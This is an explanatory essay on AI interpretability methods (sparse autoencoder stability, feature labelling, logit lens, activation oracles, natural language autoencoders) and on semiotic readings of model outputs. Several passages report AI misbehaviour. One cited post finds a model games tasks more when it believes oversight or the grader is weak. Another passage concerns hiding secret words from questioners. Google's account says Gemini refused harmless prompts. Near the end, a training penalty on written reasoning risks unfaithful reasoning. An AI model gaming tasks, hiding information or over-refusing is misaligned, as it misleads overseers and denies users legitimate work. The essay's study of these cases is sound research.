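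Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from one run to the next, but together they occupied nearly the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the toy generator, we can identify the plane but not the axes within it.

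More training did not remove the instability, which levelled off at about 8 per cent of features after 10 billion tokens. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately. Greater stability can therefore sometimes come with a less accurate description, which is a drawback if the aim is to find out what the model represents. These experiments used autoencoders, but attribution graphs also rely on learned features, so it would be sensible to check that a graph's main features reappear with another seed.

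### What a dead salmon has to do with it

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found signs of brain activity that seemed to match the photographs. The researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Several popular methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that automatic explanations of features from a GPT-2 with random weights could score well, although few of the features reappeared with another seed.

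The paper's basic remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network and ask how often they do as well as the trained one. With B randomised copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

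Linear probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance using any layer of the language model BERT. But no layer gave significantly better results than the randomised copies. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn to associate "dreadful" with negative reviews. The probes were probably relying on the words themselves rather than on anything BERT had worked out about them. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers gave better results than the randomised copies.

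Beating a random network is a weak test, as the paper admits, because it shows that training made a difference but not that the proposed explanation is the only one that fits. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find. If they had run only the deletion tests on the network with neurons A and B, they should report that either neuron is sufficient and that the evidence doesn't show which one the network relies on.

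### Assumptions that nobody writes down

Such a report would also state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Anyone who concludes from a patching experiment that a model uses a certain route assumes, for instance, that the patch did not activate another route that is normally inactive. *Position* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) calls these identification assumptions, a term from economics, and checks whether researchers disclose them.

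The first review covered ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that claim requires, and three more did so partly. Two people then assessed 30 papers. They also found no dedicated section, and judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers substituted a test score for an assumption, depending on how their disagreements were resolved.

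The second audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two assessors worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, where one wouldn't expect a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Even the first audit doesn't show how common the omission is, because Lin and Liu chose its ten papers deliberately rather than at random. But it does show that some of the field's best-known work leaves readers to find the assumptions for themselves.

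### Which ambiguities matter

One reply is that scientists often accept several descriptions of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a pendulum in different terms but predict the same swing. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier, and few worry about which is true.

Researchers can compare two models' mechanisms without settling on a description of either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models solve a task in the same way. They alter parts of one model that seem irrelevant to the task, so the altered variant should still work in the same way. If the variant's internal states are no closer to the original's than to the second model's, the original and the second model probably share a method.

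Sun and Toneva tested this on models built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some models sorted the list and others counted duplicates. The average similarity between sorting and counting models was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while different sorting methods averaged 0.43. On the task with the two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models were much more similar within each family (0.73 and 0.92 on average) than between families (0.13), which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. The approach doesn't fully avoid the identifiability problem, since researchers must already know which parts of a language model are irrelevant to the task. But it suggests that they can establish some facts about a mechanism before agreeing on how to describe it.

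The comparison with physics works well for the rotated toy generators. Anyone can translate one set of rules into the other, the two agree about every blob, and an artist who wants brighter blobs can use either. The comparison doesn't work for the network with neurons A and B, because the rival accounts of that network agree only until someone changes a single neuron, and then at least two of them are wrong. Many of the 45,543 explanations of "exclusive or" may conflict in the same way, because a circuit that leaves out a neuron doesn't show what changing that neuron would do in the intact network.

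Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the explanation will be used. A biologist who uses a VAE to compare types of cell can't treat an axis as a real biological factor just because the model found it, but may be able to rely on distances along the surface. A company that uses one feature as a fraud alarm needs the alarm to work on new cases, but doesn't need the feature to reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed. If the company retrains the autoencoder, it should test the alarm again.

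The ambiguity is most serious when engineers want to remove a dangerous behaviour. Suppose a model can produce instructions for a weapon by two routes, and the engineers find one of them. Their account passes the usual test, because that route alone is enough to produce the instructions. But when they delete the route, the model still produces the instructions by the other one.

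## Whether naming an internal feature is already interpretation

Engineers who search a model for a pathway that produces weapon instructions rely on feature labels to recognise it. Features come without names, so someone has to decide that one stands for "Texas" or "nerve gas". A semiotician might reasonably ask how that decision differs from a reader's interpretation of a poem.

### Writing a label and testing it

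Nothing in the training of a sparse autoencoder requires its features to make sense to anybody, so the labels come afterwards. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the usual procedure, which OpenAI researchers first automated for the neurons of GPT-2:

1. Collect the passages of text in which the feature is most active.
2. Have a person or a language model propose a label for what these passages have in common.
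3. Use the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages.
4. Score the label by how well the predictions match the real activations.

Suppose an invented feature responds to four sentences like this:

| Sentence | Activation | Apology? | Bad news? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, your flight has been cancelled." | 9 | yes | yes |
| "We apologise, but the hotel is full." | 8 | yes | yes |
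| "The bridge will stay closed until spring." | 3 | no | yes |
| "Sorry I'm early!" | 0 | yes | no |

A labeller who saw only the two strongest examples could write "apologies" or "bad news", and both labels would fit. The weaker examples favour "bad news", but "something is unavailable" also fits all four sentences. To tell these two labels apart, someone would have to think of trying a sentence such as "Your grandmother has pneumonia".

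Šekrst and Geld repeat the OpenAI researchers' warning that such a score can't show whether a label describes what the feature does or something that merely accompanies it. A label of the second kind may fail when the texts change. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests for such failures by checking whether features whose labels describe a sentence's meaning still respond when the sentence is paraphrased, translated, or, in Serbian, switched between Latin and Cyrillic script. If a "bad news" feature stopped responding when only the alphabet changed, its label would be at best incomplete.

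The scores also depend on the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a test called "fuzzing", in which a judge model is given a label and some passages with marked words, and decides whether every marked word fits the label. In another test, the judge rates how clearly whole passages express the concept. The paper concludes that choices of this kind in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in scores, so scores from different laboratories may not be comparable.

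An intruder test needs no label. The judge sees several examples that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this test to a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. With four activating examples and one intruder, a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time. The judge beat chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level on 61 of 141 sampled features, when about seven would be expected by luck if none had a recognisable pattern. The other 80 may have patterns too faint to detect in the 24 to 54 trials each feature got, but for now any name for them would be largely invented.

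Even a good label depends on how much text the feature covers. In June 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a chatbot that was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9 and answered 95 (the right answer is 88). When researchers trained an autoencoder on single tokens, the most active features concerned digits and arithmetic. When they trained one on the average over a whole turn of the conversation, the most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Both descriptions seem true. A judge using the token features could pick the right turn from ten candidates 95 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent with the averaged features. But the judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77 per cent of the time.

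### Reading a state as the next word

Other methods skip the features and put the whole activation into words. The oldest of those that Barez and colleagues survey is the logit lens, from 2020. A language model ends its computation by comparing the final hidden state with one direction for each token in its vocabulary. These directions make up the unembedding matrix, W. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state h after an earlier layer ℓ:

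scores(ℓ) = W · h(ℓ)

Take a model whose hidden states have two numbers and whose vocabulary has three words, with the directions (1, 0) for "Dallas", (0.6, 0.8) for "Texas" and (0, 1) for "Austin". To get a word's score, multiply matching numbers and add:

| Layer | Hidden state | Dallas | Texas | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (3, 1) | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 20 | (3, 3) | 3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Last | (1, 4) | 1 | 3.8 | 4 |

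The leading word changes from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but this may not be a train of thought, because the matrix suits the last layer and the middle layers may organise their information differently. Barez and colleagues add that finding a word with the lens shows at most that it can be recovered from the state, not that the model used it.

The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer that brings the result close to the model's final prediction. The words it shows therefore predict the output more accurately, but it tends to skip intermediate steps. For example, it might show "Austin" where the logit lens shows "Texas". The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change to the state would, on average, affect later outputs. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it works best between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers.

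All three lenses give single tokens. If a model splits "photoperiodism", the response of plants to the length of the day, into several tokens, the lens may show only "photo", which could also refer to a photograph. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores whole phrases instead. As a check, it swaps in the state from another text, which should change the ranking of phrases.

### Asking a model what a state contains

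Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues also describe, uses a language model to put its own internal states into words. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", overwrite the state at the question mark with the one they want to read, and let the model continue the pattern. A state that represents Texas should produce "Texas". However, nobody trained the model to process states inserted this way, so it may distort them.

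LatentQA trains a verbaliser, a model that answers questions about activations. In one example, researchers tell a model to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply and save its activations. They then train the verbaliser to answer questions such as how the assistant crafts its responses. The answer should mention self-assured victory.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested LatentQA and Patchscopes on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 the original text and the question, but no activations. The LatentQA verbaliser averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the copy without activations 0.64. High scores on these questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser extracts any information from the activations beyond what was in the text.

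In a further experiment, they trained a verbaliser on biographies of made-up people with made-up favourite foods, drinks and games. The model under study had never seen the biographies, so a faithful report of its activations could not have contained these facts. Yet when the model read one of the names, the LatentQA verbaliser gave the favourite food from the biography 45 per cent of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since there were at most ten foods to choose from, but the activation supplied at most a name, so even a lucky answer had to come from the verbaliser.

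Tests with hidden information are more demanding, because the input text doesn't reveal the answer. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained verbalisers on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicting the words just before or after a given activation. They tested these oracles on 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracles found the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that examines the model's internals. They also identified secret instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent.

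They repeated a version of the test with invented people, this time training only the model under study on the biographies. Given activations from a sentence containing just the name, oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of the questions correctly, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so they were apparently reading something from the activations. But they often guess and do not signal doubt. In the secret-word test, roughly four answers in five were wrong, and a user could not have told which ones from the wording. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training data and proposes using better conversations and activations from several layers.

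### Rebuilding a state from its description

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖². The usual score is

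1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

so 0 is no better than guessing the mean and 1 is perfect. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the two models communicate through the ordinary meaning of the words and not through a private code.

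Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score shows only that a description identifies the state. They imagine a description with two claims, that the state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be missing or false without lowering the score. Even if the second claim affects the reconstruction, it raises the score whenever it moves the vector closer to the target, whether or not the claim is true.

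The developers' own results support this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the input text and found that losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one on a related subject did more damage than losing an unrelated one. For a passage on Korean history, for instance, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. A related error like this still helps the reconstructor find the right region, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Readers can check such claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model is deciding in the same way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because nobody knows the true computation.

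*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides more direct evidence. As such autoencoders were trained for longer, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for telling when a book was written or which technique a model used on a maths problem. Rewarding true claims about the text made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing so for too long made them vague.

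They also found that the descriptions can contain information missing from a model's answers. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described how the activations of a model with a secret word differed from those of the model it was derived from, and recovered the word in most cases.

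Such descriptions have so far been less useful for predicting behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from real prompts and tested what caused it. In one case, the model Gemma misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two quantities were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools tested (activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and labelled autoencoder features) improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. Their output almost always mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of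 cases.

### The label as an interpretant

Peirce's terms fit this practice well. The activation is a sign, and the label is an interpretant. Labelling the activation "bad news" means reading it as a sign of something in the text that caused it, while labelling it "deciding to soften bad news" means reading it as a sign of what the model will do next. The labelling procedure and the reconstruction score mostly test the first kind of reading, and Šekrst and Geld object when people treat the result as evidence for the second.

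The labeller's vocabulary limits which interpretants are available. A logit lens produces only tokens, and Sofroniew and colleagues could find only emotions that were on their word list. The natural language autoencoder can use all of English, but it learned its style from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had prompted to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. Anthropic writes in its public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The descriptions do read like thoughts, but that is weak evidence for the claim, since the researchers had asked for thoughts.

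In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) apply the humanities' theory of interpretation to generative AI. They write that decoding embeddings, the model's own conversion of vectors into outputs, "is also an interpretive act" because it often involves probabilities and so leaves room for several interpretations. This doesn't seem sufficient, since a lottery machine also has many possible results and interprets nothing. The phrase fits researchers better. When they multiply a hidden state by a matrix, the result is fixed, but they choose to describe it as what the model is "considering", and they could be wrong.

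Kommers and colleagues also hold that several valid interpretations of a cultural work can coexist. Some labels can coexist too, such as "arithmetic" and "wrong answers to number puzzles" for the same turn. But "apologies" and "bad news" can't, because they lead to opposite predictions about "Sorry I'm early!".

In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect subjective human choices, including how abstract the description should be. They leave open whether researchers should accept several valid interpretations or expect only one. An example elsewhere in the survey suggests that some disagreements get resolved. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn the operations of group theory, a branch of algebra. A 2024 paper called that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a 2025 paper found gaps in both and gave a broader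 account that covered them. Literary critics also revise one another's readings, but they can rarely use a measurement to show that an earlier reading was wrong.

### What an intervention can settle about a name

Researchers can test an interpretation of a network's features by changing the features and seeing how the output changes. Swapping the Texas features for California ones, for example, produced "Sacramento", which would hardly have happened if the features had stood for cattle or oil. Most readings of texts never face such a test. A critic who reads the fog in *Bleak House* as an image of the law could print a version without the fog and ask readers whether the lawyers were easier to understand, but this would test the readers more than the novel.

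The test rules out a name only if a rival name predicts a different result. Šekrst and Geld compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both refer to Texas, but only the first indicates how the model reached Texas from the prompt. Swapping in California cannot decide between them. A prompt about Houston might help. If the same features had the same effect there, the label would not need to mention Dallas. There may be no test that could decide between "Texas" and "the Lone Star State", in which case the choice is a matter of style.

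Words such as "plan" and "belief" are harder to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that it normally ended with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This supports "rabbit" as part of the label more strongly than it supports "plan", because a state that only made the word "rabbit" more likely could respond in much the same way.

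The researchers recognised this problem and ran another experiment, in which they told the model that even numbers earned a reward before a user asked it for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When they edited the description so that even numbers carried a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers. The researchers consider this evidence of a "latent belief". Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect on a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. This seems right, but further experiments could rule out some of these explanations. A belief about the reward should also affect the model's answer when someone asks how the scoring works, whereas a mere leaning towards even numbers should not.

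A failed intervention can be harder to interpret than a successful one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) copied five selected features from one prompt to another to see whether GPT-2 would change its choice of verb. With the standard set of features, this never worked in 512 prompts, and with the best set it worked about 9 per cent of the time. The features may have had little to do with verbs, or five may have been too few.

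The invented "bad news" feature could also pass its test on new sentences and still have an unexpected effect when someone intervened on it. For example, turning it up might make the model apologise in a message that contained no bad news. The label "apologies" would then describe the feature's effect but not what activates it. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore has an automated agent interpret both what activates each feature and what the feature does, and counts an interpretation as successful only if it meets all three criteria. For this feature, the agent would need a longer label, such as "detects bad news and prompts an apology".

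## Whether interpretation can do the work of causal explanation

A label such as "detects bad news and prompts an apology" describes a feature's cause and effect, but not how a traveller whose flight has just been cancelled will interpret the apology. One traveller may find it kind, while another may take it as a hint that no refund is coming. Semioticians study such questions, and some hope the same methods will also show how a model works. Whether these methods can do so depends on what one wants to find out.

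### Ink and writing

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, argue that a complete and accurate description of how a language model generates a text would not establish what the text means or what role it plays. They compare the model to a pen. Someone could describe every movement of a lawyer's pen, and how the ink settled on the paper, without learning whether the argument on the page is sound.

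A 2025 paper by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc compares human judgement with text generation in seven matching stages and warns that fluent text can take the place of judgement. In their response, Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but find the comparison unfair, because the paper includes the human's experience, colleagues and institutions but mostly considers the model on its own.

They prefer to study the whole sequence from the prompt to the consequences. In one of their examples, a clinician asks a general-purpose language model for advice. Another clinician uses the same model through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary, and requires a countersignature before any claim enters the patient's record. The model may work in nearly the same way both times, but only the second setup lets the clinician easily check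 where a claim came from and makes a named person responsible for it.

Cabitza and Colombo use Peirce's terms to describe what the first clinician lacks. A generated sentence about a drug dose is an index of the activations that produced it, just as smoke is an index of fire. It need not be an index of any clinical trial, even if it is true and reads like a medical journal. Cabitza and Colombo call the loss of this connection to evidence the "de-indexicalization" of warrant (warrant is whatever entitles someone to make a claim).

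The example of the clinicians supports a narrower conclusion than the example of the pen. The guideline passages, the screen layout and the countersignature are also causes, and an engineer who traced the whole system, not just the model, would find them. But tracing causes does not settle whether the advice is justified or who should be held responsible for it.

None of this makes the latent space unknowable. The argument starts from the assumption that the engineer has a complete causal account, so it would apply equally to a model that people understood perfectly. It supports semiotics as a complement to engineering, not as a replacement for it. Cabitza and Colombo call the two levels of analysis "different, although connected". Suppose a will is dated 1950, and a chemist finds that its ink contains a pigment nobody made before 1970. The wording might give no hint of the forgery, but the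 discovery changes the will's effect in court.

The distinction is much older than language models. In *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, Razeghi (2026) recounts how the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey contrasted the causal explanations of the natural sciences with the understanding sought by the human sciences, which reconstructs the experience expressed in texts, artworks and actions. The vocabulary has since become confusing. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call an effort to make a model's decisions understandable to its users an "explanation attempt", and an effort to find out how the model really works an "interpretation attempt", though Dilthey would have called the latter explanation.

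### What an output means to its readers

Semiotics is well suited to working out what a picture or text conveys, and researchers have begun to automate the task. Jiang and Chen (2026) observe in *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* that the usual scores for generated pictures reward realism, general appeal or a literal match with the prompt. These scores work poorly for a prompt like "in the spirit of Guernica", because Picasso's painting conveys outrage at war through harsh tones and distorted figures rather than a realistic battlefield.

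Jiang and Chen treat image generation as two acts of interpretation. A person has something in mind and writes a prompt, which is a sign of it. The generator turns the prompt into an internal representation, which they count as an interpretant, and then into a picture. The picture is a new sign, which a viewer interprets in turn. Their measure of success is

quality = −distance(meaning recovered from the prompt, meaning recovered from the picture)

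Their evaluator, SemJudge, never computes this distance as a number. It has a language model that can process images do the following:

1. Break the prompt into signs, and write down what each one stands for and how someone might interpret it.
2. Do the same for two pictures made from that prompt, linking signs to regions of the picture where possible.
3. Choose the picture that conveys the prompt's meaning better, and cite the signs that decided the matter.

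To test SemJudge, Jiang and Chen worked with 12 experts on prompts about motifs with established meanings in religion, literature and art. They generated 935 pictures with 16 models and used the experts' majority choice as the right answer for each pair. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, a tau of τ means agreement on a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, which gives the approximate percentages here:

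| Judge | Kendall's tau | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore, which scores the match with the prompt | 0.04 | 52% |
| PickScore, which predicts people's preferences | 0.20 | 60% |
| ArtCoT, which analyses form | 0.29 | 65% |
| SemJudge, using the small model Qwen-9B | 0.53 | 77% |
| SemJudge, using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 87% |
| Majority of non-experts | 0.79 | 90% |

SemJudge also did well on 600 multiple-choice questions about what the pictures meant. With the Gemini model, it answered 92.4 per cent correctly, compared with 93.2 per cent for experts and 81.5 per cent for non-experts.

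It is less clear how much of this is due to Peirce. When Jiang and Chen had the same Qwen model choose between pictures without listing any signs, tau was 0.48. In that comparison, a list of signs raised it to 0.55, and a more elaborate list raised it only to 0.51. These values mean agreement on about 74, 78 and 76 per cent of the pairs. Most of SemJudge's lead over ArtCoT, which used the same Qwen model, therefore seems to come from simply asking a capable model about meaning. Signs listed by a stronger model helped a weaker judge much more, raising its tau from 0.28 to 0.52. But such a list also passes on the stronger model's interpretation of the pictures, so this result doesn't isolate the value of Peirce's categories either.

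Jiang and Chen also found that four other evaluators agreed with people mainly on pictures whose meaning depends on resemblance. SemJudge showed no such bias, but the estimate of its bias is uncertain. If the margin of error is about equal in both directions, the data can't rule out a bias as strong as PickScore's.

SemJudge receives the prompt and the pictures but nothing from inside the generator, even though the theory includes the generator's internal representation. A high score therefore means that a picture conveys what the prompt called for, and two generators that work in entirely different ways could earn the same score. Experts also rated the evaluators' explanations for "causal agreement", but this concerned the reasons for preferring one picture to another rather than what caused either picture.

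An experiment on the generator couldn't replace this kind of judgement. Researchers might find the activations that put a lily into a picture of the Annunciation, where it traditionally stands for Mary's purity, and still not know whether viewers understand the symbol. To find out, they would have to show some viewers the picture without the lily, as a critic could test readers on *Bleak House* without the fog. Causal methods can thus contribute to the study of meaning if researchers apply them to viewers and readers.

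### What makes a reading a good one

Jiang and Chen collected more than 38,000 judgements from non-experts and used them to remove tasks on which people disagreed too much. This makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out pictures that reasonable people interpret differently. Jiang and Chen acknowledge that contemporary conceptual art and minority traditions may not be well represented, partly because stable shared judgements about them are hard to obtain.

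Scholars of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, would count such disagreements as part of the subject. Kommers and colleagues argue that how to judge an interpretation depends on the context and on the assumptions behind it. They also want interpreters to preserve ambiguity where it enriches a work, since a poem loses much of its interest when every ambiguity is resolved. They recommend that tests of generative AI run over several exchanges, include people, and take account of the cultural setting as well as the output.

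Razeghi proposes six more specific criteria for cases where people use language models to interpret texts, for instance in law or education. Suppose a city official asks a model whether a bylaw that says "No vehicles in the park" applies to bicycles. On Razeghi's criteria, a good answer would have these qualities:

- Part–whole integrity: its reading of "vehicles" fits the rest of the bylaw.
- Sensitivity to ambiguity: it recognises that the word may or may not cover bicycles.
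- Plurality: it sets out more than one defensible reading.
- Evidence and traceability: it cites passages that the official can look up.
- Reflexivity: it makes its scope and uncertainty clear.
- Appropriation: the official can use it in their own deliberation instead of just accepting it.

These are sensible standards for advice about a bylaw, and Razeghi notes that researchers can already measure several of them. But they don't test claims about how a model produced its answer. An interpreter could meet all six and still be wrong about the mechanism, because none of them requires a prediction that an experiment could refute. For example, Dondero could do better on plurality by listing every rival explanation for the crowded Mona Lisa, without finding out which was right.

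Cabitza and Colombo unintentionally give another reason for caution when they recall the Dadaists, who used chance and broken syntax to frustrate readers' expectations. Readers still found parody, protest or absurdity in the results. If people can find meaning in words assembled by chance, then finding a coherent meaning in a model's output is weak evidence that the meaning had anything to do with how the model produced it.

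An interpretation can also become a claim about mechanism, which can be false. Kommers and colleagues describe attention in a transformer as "the hermeneutic circle in action". In the hermeneutic circle, readers revise their view of a part in light of the whole, and of the whole in light of its parts. But in most models that generate text, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Someone who finishes a detective novel sees the first chapter differently, whereas the model's hidden states for that chapter don't change as it processes the rest. Later states can contain a revised version of the chapter, so the comparison is partly right.

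### Where a pattern comes from

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini app for a picture of a pope got photorealistic images of popes of different genders and skin colours. On 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" over its pictures of historical figures.

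Anyone could see that the female popes departed from history, since historians broadly agree that there has never been one. *Vantablack. Generative AI as premonition* (2025), an essay on the politics of generated images, argues that it makes no sense to call such pictures wrong, because they don't record anything. On this view, an old white man with a beatific smile would have been no more accurate. The pictures show "generic pastness", the scholar Roland Meyer's phrase for endless variations on clichés about the past. This seems half right. A generated pope doesn't record any particular pope, but a picture can be inaccurate without depicting a particular individual, as a drawing of a spider with six legs would be.

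The pictures themselves fit several causes. The training data may have included female popes, and the essay reproduces a woodcut from a 1539 edition of Boccaccio's book on famous women to suggest where one might come from. Google might also have added words to users' prompts or adjusted the model's weights. Statistics could narrow this down. Suppose a model that followed its training data drew a woman in one pope picture out of 100. The probability of exactly two women in a batch of four would be

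6 · 0.01² · 0.99² ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. A reader who knew the figure of 1 in 100 could almost rule out the training data as the whole explanation. But readers of Gemini's pictures didn't know it, and people are more likely to share a surprising pope than an ordinary one, so the pictures that went viral weren't a fair sample. *Vantablack* reasons that the training data alone would have been unlikely to produce them, and then relies on Google for the actual cause.

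Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's account on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had built the feature on the Imagen 2 model and tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

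Looking at the images of popes could not have shown that Google wanted the range and had overlooked the exceptions. Outsiders with access to Imagen 2 outside the app could have run the same prompts in both places. A difference would have pointed to something Google had added as the cause, but it would not have revealed Google's intention. Dondero's colleagues were in a similar position with DALL·E's ten female executives.

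Raghavan's account has weaknesses too. He doesn't specify whether "tuning" meant training the model further, rewriting prompts or something else. He was also speaking for a company under heavy criticism, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an honest mistake.

Raghavan's explanation also did not settle what the pictures meant. *Vantablack* argues that any decision about which patterns to correct is political, including the decision to correct none, and asks who authorised Google's managers and engineers to make it. People can accept everything Raghavan wrote and still disagree about that.

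Researchers are trying to rely less on this kind of after-the-fact account. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It is meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Such measurements require access to the training process, which people who see only the finished pictures don't have.

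### What happens when something changes

Someone who has seen many outputs can often guess what the next one will look like. Predicting what will happen after somebody changes the model is harder, as the toy generator shows. If the generator draws its two latent numbers independently from a standard bell curve, brightness (2·z1 + z2) and roundness (z1 − z2) have a covariance of 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1. The variance of brightness is 2² + 1² = 5, so a blob that is one unit brighter is on average 1/5 of a unit rounder.

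An observer could learn this rule from the blobs alone and use it to estimate a new blob's roundness from its brightness. But if an engineer makes the blobs brighter by raising z2, roundness falls by one unit for each added unit of brightness, while the observer's rule predicts that it will rise.

Researchers can experiment on a model without looking inside it by changing its situation. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, investigates why models sometimes game a task instead of doing what the user wanted. The behaviour might be a crude habit, for example, or a failed attempt to do what the user wants. These interpretations lead to different predictions, because a crude habit shouldn't depend on whether anyone is watching. The post reports that beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success all causally influenced whether DeepSeek v4 Pro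 gamed a task. It concludes that the behaviour is more than a crude habit.

Interpretation and experiment were both needed here. Somebody had to think of the possible motives before anyone could test them, and a critic used to asking why a character acts might think of some that an engineer would miss. The tests of verbalisers on surprising behaviour also showed that access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

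### What the text leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but training can make this text a less reliable record of how they reached the answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, which earn a high score without really doing the task, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

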